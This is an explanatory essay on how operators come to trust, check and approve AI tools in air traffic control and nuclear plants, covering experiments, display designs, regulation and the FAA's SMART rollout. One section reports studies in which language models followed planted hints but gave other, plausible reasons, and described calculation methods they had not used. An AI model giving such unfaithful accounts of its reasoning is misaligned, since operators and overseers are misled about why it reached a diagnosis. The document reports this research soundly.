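Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the French participants inconsistently, since a later table lists them as licensed operators. The statistics suggest there were only about six, too few to support a claim that automation had no effect.

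Jamieson and Skraaning published the Halden results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Crews worked through procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. In some runs a valve failed to close, much as one had at Three Mile Island. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and had better situation awareness, which contradicts the lumberjack effect.

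### Objections to the Halden claim

Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, such as a procedure system suggesting a wrong step, but at Halden the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. More help from a working system could well make a plant fault easier to handle, so the result may not conflict with the theory.

They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were at a given time. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, as happened to the crew at Three Mile Island. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure, saying that it had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment.

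The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight. They have a good point, because F, a statistic that compares the differences between conditions with chance variation, was 5.12 for these ratings and 2.68 for situation awareness, from the same number of observations. The result that favours the theory is therefore statistically stronger, although operators can misjudge their own performance, as the controllers in the FAA simulation did.

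Eight crews may also be too few. A comparison of two degrees of automation across eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the gains that more automation is supposed to bring.

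Jamieson and Skraaning are right that student experiments are a weak basis for designing a control room, but they have not shown that the lumberjack effect disappears in one. Metzger and Parasuraman found that experienced air traffic controllers did worse with an inaccurate aid than without one, so licensed experts are not immune. The important case for an AI diagnosis tool is a wrong diagnosis, and the 2002 experiment at Halden did not include an equivalent error.

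Newer experiments may fill this gap. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, a set of slides by Skraaning (2024), describes studies in which single operators run a simulated small modular reactor while its automation fails in less obvious ways. For example, the automation may keep pursuing its goal without detecting a fault in the plant, or compensate for the fault and so hide it, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. The researchers also plan to test ways of helping operators cope. The slides contain no results.

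### How much of the box to open

Skraaning and colleagues' 2020 report for Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which does nuclear energy research for the US government, reviews earlier work and contains no new experiment. It describes three kinds of design. Operators understand how the automation works in a glass box but see nothing of its workings in a black box, sometimes because the designers wanted it that way. The report calls the design between these a translucent box, which gives operators a simplified account of a system that nobody can fully explain.

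Hidden automation can be a good choice. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid without showing the driver how, and it saves thousands of lives a year. But Boeing hid a system in the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. In two accidents that killed 346 people, in 2018 and 2019, the system worked as programmed but received false readings from a faulty sensor. The pilots fought it without being able to see it working. A reactor diagnosis tool carries the same risk because it also depends on sensors that can fail.

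The best-known framework for showing operators a machine's reasoning comes from US military research and divides transparency into levels. Skraaning and colleagues found the evidence for it inconsistent. More transparency sometimes improved performance and trust, but its effects on workload and situation awareness were mostly weak or absent. Different experiments had also put different information at the same level, so a poor result might be due to the framework itself or only to one designer's version of it.

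At best, most AI diagnosis tools are likely to show operators only part of their reasoning. Skraaning and colleagues found no established method for designing a display of this reasoning, so developers have to decide for themselves what to show.

### From sensor readings to a procedure

A diagnosis tool starts with plant readings such as pressures, water levels, flows and radiation. Developers usually train its network on a simulator, because real plants have too few faults to learn from. They simulate each abnormal state many times at different severities and label the readings with the correct diagnosis. In the control room, the network receives live readings and scores each state on its list.

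A common formula turns these scores into confidence levels that add up to 100%:

confidence in state i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score) over all the states on the list

The table shows invented scores for a list of only three states. It compares a fault the network was trained on with one it was not.

| State on the list | Familiar fault: score | Familiar fault: confidence | Unknown fault: score | Unknown fault: confidence |
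|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking steam generator tube | 4 | 72% | −3 | 96% |
| Leak elsewhere in the reactor circuit | 3 | 27% | −7 | 2% |
| Faulty pump | 0 | 1% | −7 | 2% |

The network's confidence figure is higher for the unfamiliar fault. All its scores for that fault are low, so none of the three states fits well, but the formula uses only the differences between scores. The 96% means only that a tube leak fits much better than the other two states, but an operator could easily read it as a 96% chance that a tube is leaking. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar readings, though that check can also fail.

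An explanation method then estimates how much each signal contributed to the answer. Cho and Lee, at a Korean university, designed a display that shows these contributions on a diagram of the plant, with the most influential systems in red, the next in orange and the least in yellow. Selecting a system brings up its main readings and their trends. The operator can see where to look but not whether the diagnosis is right, because a broken radiation monitor that causes a wrong diagnosis will also have a large contribution. Reactor operators might also object to the red, as air traffic controllers did on ARTIMATION's heat map.

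The operator then decides which abnormal procedure to enter. Cho and Lee's display helps by listing the procedure's entry conditions as true or false. But many leaks lower the water level and make the pumps work harder, so a table that gives every condition the same weight could reassure an operator with two true conditions that fit both candidate procedures. Radiation on the steam side is a better sign of which procedure applies.

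### What the operator sees first

Cho and Lee started from the operators' tasks, using an NRC method that divides the handling of a fault into detecting it, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. They then listed the likely mistakes at each stage. For example, the display shows the diagnosis and the reasons for it to help an operator who has confused one cause with another. It also shows the time left before a trip to help an operator who misjudges the time available.

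They say their display offers several candidate diagnoses instead of a single confirmed one, but the screen first shows only one, in a yellow panel with the number and name of the matching procedure. A button beside it opens the procedure. The alternatives and their confidence levels appear only when the operator selects the first diagnosis. In the example above, an operator in a hurry would see "tube leak" and might never learn that the network gave 27% to a different leak.

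This arrangement makes sense because operators dealing with many alarms need a short answer, and the experts in ARTIMATION also preferred the simplest display. But a wrong answer is most dangerous when operators have no time to look further. One compromise would be to show the second candidate automatically whenever it is close to the first, along with the reading that best distinguishes the two.

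The display also includes checks for faulty instruments, but these appear only when the system finds a fault, so an empty space could mean that the instruments are sound or that the system missed a fault. Cho and Lee associate an AI model with each kind of information on the screen, so the information used to check one black-box model may come from another. An operator can compare a reading with the limit printed in a procedure without relying on any of these models.

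Cho and Lee claim that their layout reduces mental effort and supports faster, more accurate judgement. They plan to test this by connecting the display to a plant simulator and measuring operators' situation awareness, response time and accuracy. The test will be much more informative if some of the diagnoses shown are wrong.

### Assuming trust and measuring it

Cho and Lee write that the industry has to build trust in AI step by step, and that the value of a diagnosis depends on whether an operator can judge its credibility, but they don't list trust among the things they plan to measure. Their paper explains how an operator might come to trust a diagnosis, without showing that any operator has. The 2011 Halden slides do report a measured effect on trust, but for displays of conventional automation.

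Even a measured rise in trust would be ambiguous, because explanations could raise trust while making it less well calibrated. Suppose operators rate their trust in each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Without explanations, they average 70 for correct diagnoses and 50 for wrong ones. With explanations, they average 85 and 80. Average trust rises by more than 20 points if the two kinds of diagnosis are equally common, but the gap between their ratings shrinks from 20 points to 5.

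### Language models in the plant

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to generate text, and it can answer questions in ordinary sentences. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, suggest that operators could ask one about the state of the plant instead of gathering the readings themselves. INL's maintenance program VIPER already diagnoses equipment faults, and researchers have added a chat window so that people who do not know machine learning can ask about its results.

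Language models sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as their correct ones. An operator who misses the error may draw the wrong conclusion about the plant, and one who catches it may stop using the tool, even for questions where it is reliable.

Yamani and colleagues looked for research on what drives trust in such tools and found 41 papers. Of these, 21 discussed the trustworthiness of the system, nine its performance, five the operator's skill and six perceived risk. These counts don't measure which factor matters most to an operator. Most of the work concerns automation or AI in general, and Yamani and colleagues say that nobody has studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models.

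Higher risk made people rely more on automation in some studies and less in others. Both are plausible for a reactor operator, who might rely on a tool because a fault is urgent or avoid it because a mistake would be serious.

The review borrows a simple model from Stanton and Jensen of the US standards institute NIST:

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

T is user u's trust in a system with characteristics s in situation a. UTP is the user's general readiness to trust, and PST is how trustworthy the system seems to that user in that situation. Nobody has yet worked out the function f. Yamani and colleagues propose calculating s by adding up six qualities from a language model benchmark: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

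Adding the six scores together is a questionable choice for a control room. A model that scores 9 out of 10 on five qualities and 1 on truthfulness gets 46 points, while one that scores 7 on all six gets 42. The first model would rank higher even though most of its output to the operator might be false. Setting a minimum score for truthfulness would make more sense than letting a high privacy score offset a low one for truthfulness. Yamani and colleagues do say that the weights need more research.

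Yamani and colleagues discuss retrieval as one remedy. The model looks up plant documents and bases its answer on them, so the operator can compare the answer with the source. However, they warn that too much retrieved material can make the important part hard to find. They are also testing whether colours that mark the model's confidence in each statement affect people's trust, behaviour and eye movements. In further work, they will compare university students with Idaho National Laboratory employees. This should help show whether knowledge of nuclear energy matters, but the employees are not necessarily licensed operators.

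### Letting physics make the diagnosis

In 2024 Akshay Dave, Tat Nghia Nguyen and Richard Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory combined a language model with a physics-based diagnostic tool. The tool finds the fault, and the language model explains it and answers questions about it.

A simplified example shows how physics can identify a fault without training data, in steps an engineer can follow. Suppose three meters measure the flow along a pipe with no branches. If they read 50, 47 and 50 kilograms per second, the middle meter is probably wrong, because water that leaked out before the middle meter could not have returned by the third. If they read 50, 47 and 47, either water is leaking between the first two meters or the first meter reads too high. A pressure or temperature measurement might settle which.

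This arrangement makes the explanation much easier to check, because the reasons exist before the language model puts them into words. An operator or a second program can compare the text with the tool's output. The language model can still misstate the result, for example by reporting a leak when the tool had not ruled out a bad meter. The display should therefore show the tool's result beside the text.

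Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system on a molten-salt facility, where it connected faults to sensor data and answered questions. The demonstration shows that the combination can work, but not how operators would respond. Physics-based diagnosis needs enough sensors and an accurate description of how the plant's components connect.

### Looking inside a model trained on reactor documents

If a language model does the reasoning itself, researchers can try to examine its internal calculations. Yoon Pyo Lee tried this with Gemma, a small Google model, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025). Lee generated 1,304 questions and answers from documents about boiling water reactors, trained the model further on 80% of them, and tested it on the rest.

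He then compared the model before and after this training and picked the six neurons (small calculating units) in one of its last layers whose average activity had changed most. To see whether they mattered, he set their output to zero while the model answered the test questions.

Answers were scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Training raised the average score from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139, a small but statistically significant drop. Silencing them one at a time mostly made no clear difference, and in one case raised the score slightly, to 0.152.

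Lee's conclusion that nuclear knowledge can be traced to a small group of neurons seems stronger than the results support. Training added 0.123 to the score, and silencing the six neurons removed 0.011 of that, or about 9%. The other 91% must depend on something else. Lee also doesn't report silencing six neurons chosen at random, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to these six.

BLEU is a poor measure of knowledge because it scores overlap in wording, and "the valve is open" shares most of its words with "the valve is closed." Lee notes that it does not capture factual accuracy. The model's answers also shrank from an average of 71 words to 23 during training, so some of the gain may come from matching the short reference answers.

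The method is still a useful step because it changes something inside the model and records the effect, rather than prompting the model for an explanation. An operator could not use it during a fault, but engineers might one day use it to investigate a model before a plant installs it. It does not yet show whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

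A language model generates an explanation of its answer in the same way as any other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind the answer. Researchers have tested this by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions that hinted at a wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, yet their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Instead, the explanations gave other, often plausible, reasons for the wrong answer.

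Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer did somewhat better. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and current models may differ.

Anthropic's researchers have also compared a model's explanation of its reasoning with what happened inside it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the model had not used it.

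Written reasoning may be more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that models nearly always wrote out their working when a hint was too complicated to use without it. A model might need written reasoning for a hard diagnosis that takes many steps, but perhaps not for a familiar fault that it recognises at once.

None of these studies involved reactors, but there is no reason to expect a nuclear model to be an exception. Operators should not assume that a language model's stated reasons led to its diagnosis. Engineers can test this on a simulator. If the model's stated reason for diagnosing a tube leak is radiation on the steam side, they can run the same case with the radiation reading set to normal. If the diagnosis and its confidence stay the same, the radiation reading probably did not determine the diagnosis,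 although the other readings might have been enough by themselves.

A false explanation of the model's reasoning can still help an operator with the current fault. If the explanation is "Radiation is rising on the steam side," she can check that on the panel, whether or not it influenced the model. But she can't safely use the explanation to predict the model's next mistake. If she believes that the model relies on the radiation monitor, she will expect the model to fail when the monitor fails and trust it the rest of the time, and she could be wrong in both cases.

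## 2021 to 2026: Approval, responsibility and the first AI tools in service

An operator who can't rely on a tool's explanations of its output may still have good reason to use it if someone else has tested it. Controllers can't inspect the inner workings of their radar either, and they rely on the engineers who maintain it, the authority that approved it and the colleagues who report its faults.

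### What approval can replace

Assessors judge a tool during approval, when they have more time than a controller does at work. They can run a conflict tool on a year of recorded traffic, feed it bad wind forecasts and remove flight plans. A controller with two minutes left before a loss of separation has no time for such tests, so she needs the assessors to tell her how often the tool fails and in which conditions. The conditions matter because a tool that passes on its average performance may still fail often in climbs or thunderstorms.

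Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an assessor needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. Recorded air traffic can supply that many, but nobody has records of 30,000 leaking steam generator tubes. Assessors of reactor tools therefore have to use simulators, and a tool may fail where the simulator differs from the plant. The evidence also goes out of date when a vendor retrains the model.

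### Proven performance or a readable model

The philosopher Alex John London defends reliance on tested black boxes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. They have also believed in treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is shaky, proof that a system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it works. He wants doctors to use a system only for the task on which researchers have validated it.

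The best reply is that a control room differs from a clinic. A drug trial tests the same tablets that will later be prescribed, on patients like those who will take them, whereas a reactor tool matters most in events too rare to sample. Causes are also much better understood in a reactor, where engineers can calculate how a leak affects pressure and water level. Using a tool that ignores this knowledge means losing a check that medicine often lacks.

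Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, takes the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She wants developers to build models that people can read directly. She also disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities. Her main example is predicting rearrest in the United States, where a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as a proprietary program that can use more than 100 items of information.

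She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well a readable model performs. Aircraft positions and plant pressures are meaningful quantities, so her argument applies quite well to conflict tools and fault diagnosis. It is weaker for forecasts from weather images, where readable models are harder to build.

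However, a readable model may not help people catch its mistakes. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output better than others. But they were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, possibly because the extra numbers distracted them. The participants were not property experts, and an expert might have noticed that the apartment was unusual.

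London and Rudin really disagree only when the black box is more accurate than any readable model. Suppose the black box makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and the readable model makes 50. If operators catch 10% of the black box's errors, 27 remain. The readable model is then safer only if operators catch more than 46% of its errors. Researchers could measure both percentages in a simulator, but not by testing the software alone.

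### Explanations for developers, users and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both testing and explanation. According to Mehmeti and colleagues, EASA divides explainability into three kinds: one for a system's developers, one for its users during operation, and one for the people who govern and maintain it afterwards. Accident investigators also need the third kind. A developer may want to know which training data produced an error, while a controller needs to know which aircraft an advisory takes into account.

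The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) gives guidance on systems that assist a person and systems that work with one as a team. Under this guidance, developers should work out what each user needs explained. The explanation should be clear, arrive in time and let the user judge whether the output is appropriate. Developers should also define the conditions for which they have shown that the system works. The system should monitor whether it is still within those conditions and warn the user when it isn't. For a controller, that warning could be more useful than a chart of the inputs that influenced an advisory. The system should also record enough data for someone to explain its behaviour later.

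The guidance is not binding and does not require Rudin's readable models. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI, which would give developers a more definite standard to meet. EU rules already require air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their equipment, procedures or staffing before making them, whether or not the changes involve AI.

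### How the EU AI Act treats the two sectors

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems include testing, record-keeping, information that lets users interpret the output, and human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it automatically, and override it.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic control. The Act leaves civil aviation largely to aviation law, but it requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new aviation rules, including those on air traffic management. The Act therefore sets no compliance date for a tool that helps controllers manage conflicts between aircraft, and the high-risk requirements will apply to such a tool only through those aviation rules.

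Electricity supply is on the list, so a nuclear plant's AI could be high-risk if it is a safety component, which broadly means that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property. A fault-diagnosis tool might qualify, since a wrong diagnosis could lead a crew to the wrong procedure, but a program that searches manuals probably would not. The duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

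### American and British rules

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. It proposes starting with fixed models in low-risk uses and extending approval as experience grows. The distinction matters to operators because they can learn the weak spots of a fixed model. The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and mainly concerns aircraft. The FAA has a general procedure for changes to the air traffic system, in which staff identify hazards, rate their likelihood and severity, and record how they will reduce them.

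American nuclear plants must follow an older and stricter rule, Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy. Yoon Pyo Lee reads it as requiring a documented basis for the design, comprehensive testing and full traceability of a system's logic. He argues that a black box can hardly meet this standard, and that the rule has largely confined AI at nuclear facilities to non-safety roles.

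The text is somewhat more flexible than this. A licensee can verify a safety-related design by review, alternative calculations or testing, as long as the people verifying it are not the original designers. If they rely on testing, they must test a prototype under the most adverse conditions in the design. This leaves some room for London's approach, but the condition is severe for a learned model. Engineers can name the highest temperature a valve must withstand, but it is far from clear how they would find the worst combination of readings for a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

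Another US rule forbids a plant to let anyone but licensed operators and supervised trainees manipulate the reactor's controls. A diagnosis tool can advise under this rule, but a licensed person carries out the action.

Britain's ONR sets goals instead of prescribing designs. The company that runs the plant has to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. For safety software, ONR expects evidence that the developers followed good practice, as well as independent checks of the finished product. In 2024 ONR, the NRC and the Canadian regulator published joint advice on AI. They relate the evidence a developer needs to the consequences of a failure and to how much the AI can do by itself, and they discuss limiting the AI's effects with conventional safeguards. For example, a plant might let a network suggest a diagnosis while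 a simple, separate circuit shuts down the reactor at a fixed pressure. The circuit would protect the reactor even if the crew believed a wrong diagnosis, but it wouldn't help them find the right one.

### Examining an AI agent like a trainee controller

Project Bluebird has tried to assess AI agents with a test that controllers already respect. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) adapts a simulator course that the regulator has certified for trainees. The agents take the trainees' assessments, and expert instructors help to judge their performance. Academic tests often measure only losses of separation and extra miles flown. Instructors can also mark an agent down for acting too late on a problem, the kind of fault that controllers criticised in Hawk and Falcon.

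An employer could infer less from an agent's pass than from a trainee's. Examiners know from experience what people who pass can do, so they can infer abilities they did not test. A trainee who handles ten kinds of conflict safely will probably cope with an eleventh, but an agent might do well on all ten and then fail when an aircraft reports its altitude in an unusual format, which no trainee would find difficult.

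A short examination can also miss occasional errors. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake in one session out of 50 has an 82% chance of completing ten sessions without one, but only about a 0.2% chance of completing 300. An agent can run 300 sessions overnight, far more than any trainee could sit. Instructors couldn't mark them all, so the developers would have to combine a few expert assessments with automatic checks of the rest. The examination is a research method for now, and passing it does not license an agent to control traffic.

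### SMART enters service

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around Washington's three main airports. Air Space Intelligence is developing it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and is meant to reduce delays rather than improve safety. SMART forecasts traffic demand, capacity and bottlenecks at airports and in sections of airspace from hours to weeks ahead, then suggests changes to routes and departure times.

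SMART supports traffic management and does not separate aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes how SMART's recommendations reach facilities. FAA specialists in Washington examine the output and forward suggestions to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. The main users are therefore traffic managers, who have much more time to decide than a controller responding to a conflict alert.

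Adding reviewers helps catch bad suggestions only if they have different information. If three people each reject half of the bad suggestions independently, one in eight gets through, but half get through if all three make the same judgement from the same forecast. A local manager may know that a sector has a new trainee or that a storm usually arrives early, so a final local review is more valuable than another review of the same screen in Washington.

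Controllers will feel the effects of the advice without seeing it. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a controller can effectively handle up to about 15 aircraft at once in busy periods, depending on the traffic and weather. If a plan moves five flights into a sector that already has 12, the sector's controller has 17 to separate. She didn't accept an advisory, and her screen may not show that a forecast was responsible for the extra flights.

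WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not assess its effect on the workforce. The chief executive of Delta Air Lines, however, said his company was engaged in the development, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. The union's absence doesn't make the tool unsafe, but controllers know things about their sectors that may be missing from its 200 data streams. Procter and Rouncefield found that British controllers came to use imperfect tools safely by sharing what they knew about them.

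### The first results and the missing evidence

On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART. In a letter published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that some frontline staff had heard of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, they also asked about a 90-day evaluation and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. Four days later, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FAA had assessed the risks.

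Some of them feared that SMART might "hallucinate" information. That word usually refers to false statements from generative models, but Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning. Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in DC-area*, quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy calling SMART essentially "dumb AI". A predictive model can still make a wrong prediction with high confidence, for example about a storm unlike those in its training data.

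The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centers on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. By then, according to FAA figures reported by AVweb, SMART had helped staff find better routes for 180 flights, or fewer than four a day. These flights saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each, for a total of 30 hours of flying time. The FAA also cited a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, but that is about four times the average and so not typical.

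These are the agency's own figures, and the news reports give no comparison group. Traffic managers already found shorter routes before SMART, so some of the 180 flights might have saved time anyway. A better test would follow SMART's suggestions on randomly chosen days and compare delays for all flights in the region, including those that had to make room. To judge whether staff trust the tool appropriately, researchers would also need to know how many suggestions facilities rejected and how those would have turned out.

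Davis reports that officials said phased testing and staff training preceded the expansion. On 24 November two dozen House Democrats replied that they had received no substantive proof of validation. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* adds that the lawmakers cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns, and asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers.

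The lack of published tests matters more for a black box than for a readable tool. People outside the FAA can't judge SMART by its workings, so they have to judge it by its record and how the FAA tested it. The agency may have good evidence. If so, publishing it would build more trust than further assurances that humans remain in charge.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the United States for four to five hours. The timing made people suspect SMART. The FAA ruled it out on the grounds that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. Air Space Intelligence also denied any connection.

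FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a contractor's technician had been trying to install a router in Arkansas. The technician did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). He forced the change through, and a flood of signals on the backup line brought down the network. The contractor, L3Harris, attributed the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent upgrade had made worse.

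The episode shows that approving a component can guarantee little. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy said the router was sound. It failed in combination with other equipment, in a state the technician did not recognise. SMART could similarly cause trouble without any fault in its model, for instance if a data stream froze and the screen kept showing the last values. Checking the whole installation, including what users see when data are missing, would catch problems that a test of forecasting accuracy would not. Duffy also conceded that the FAA should have overseen the contractor better. This matters because operators who rely on approval also rely on the overseer.

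### AI at working nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have used AI mostly for office and maintenance work. For years, monitoring centres have used pattern-recognition software that learns how a pump or turbine normally behaves and alerts engineers to deviations. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool for Diablo Canyon, its plant in California. The tool, from Atomic Canyon, helps staff search the plant's large collection of technical documents.

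Document search is a sensible first use because an employee can check a result by opening the document and reading the passage. Checking is harder when the tool misses a document, since nothing on the screen shows that it exists. There seems to be no public account of a licensed plant crew relying on a learned model to diagnose faults, so crews' trust in the prototypes described earlier has yet to be tested in service.

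### Who answers for advice that nobody could check

Mei and colleagues asked the British public about trust and blame. Their main study had 988 participants, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. A smaller study of 301 gave similar results. Each participant read about one of three arrangements, in both air traffic control and driving: a human using AI as a tool for analysis, a human supervising an "AI trainee" that took the actions, or an "AI manager" controlling everything. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated trust in the human and the AI, then blame for a failure, and then trust after somebody had fixed the cause.

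The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model, with the AI tool as the arrangement.

| | Human controller | AI in air traffic control | Human driver | AI driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 8.8 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Trust after the repair | 7.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Blame | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

Trust in the human controller after a failure was higher than trust in the AI before one. The paper is inconsistent about which lost more trust, naming the human in its results section and the AI in its discussion. In these estimates, trust fell by more points for the controller (1.5 against 1.3) but by a slightly larger percentage for the AI (21% against 17%).

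Participants generally blamed the AI more than the human. They blamed the human more only when she was supervising the AI trainee. But the stories also differed in who made the mistake. The supervisor failed to step in when the trainee misjudged a situation, while the tool's user misjudged one herself because the AI had miscalculated. Participants may have been judging those mistakes rather than the roles.

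The story about the tool is closest to an advisory, and in it the public blamed the miscalculation more than the person who relied on it. The average gap between AI and human was only about half a point on the ten-point scale, so this may offer controllers limited reassurance. The stories also did not vary whether the human could have checked the AI's work. A follow-up study could describe two controllers who receive the same wrong advisory, one with ten seconds and no explanation, the other with two minutes and a clear view of the error. If people blamed both controllers equally, they would be ignoring what each was able to do.

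Blaming an AI also doesn't settle who is accountable, since software can't lose a licence or pay damages. The study's participants could not assign blame to the developer, the employer or the regulator. They were members of the public reacting to short stories, and courts apply different standards. Project Bluebird was the main funder, and one of the researchers works for NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, which has an interest in public acceptance of such tools.

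The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, and Three Mile Island is one of her examples. The British survey gives her argument some support in the case of the supervisor, but less in the case of the tool.

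Courts can hold managers responsible for an air traffic control accident. In July 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. A controller employed by Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was working alone at night, with the telephone system and part of the conflict alert system out of service for maintenance. He told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system was signalling a climb, and they followed his instruction. A man who had lost his family in the collision later killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent manslaughter.

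The same reasoning could apply to advice from a black box. It is fair to hold a controller responsible for traffic she could see and had time to check. Her employer is responsible for the choice of tool, the staffing and the training, and the assessor for deciding which conditions to test. A vendor who changes the model without telling anyone leaves the others relying on judgements they made about an earlier version. After an accident, investigators would need a record of the model's version, the data it received, what the screen showed and how long the operator had to respond. Without that record, the easiest fact to establish would be that the controller accepted the advice. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to record data for such investigations.
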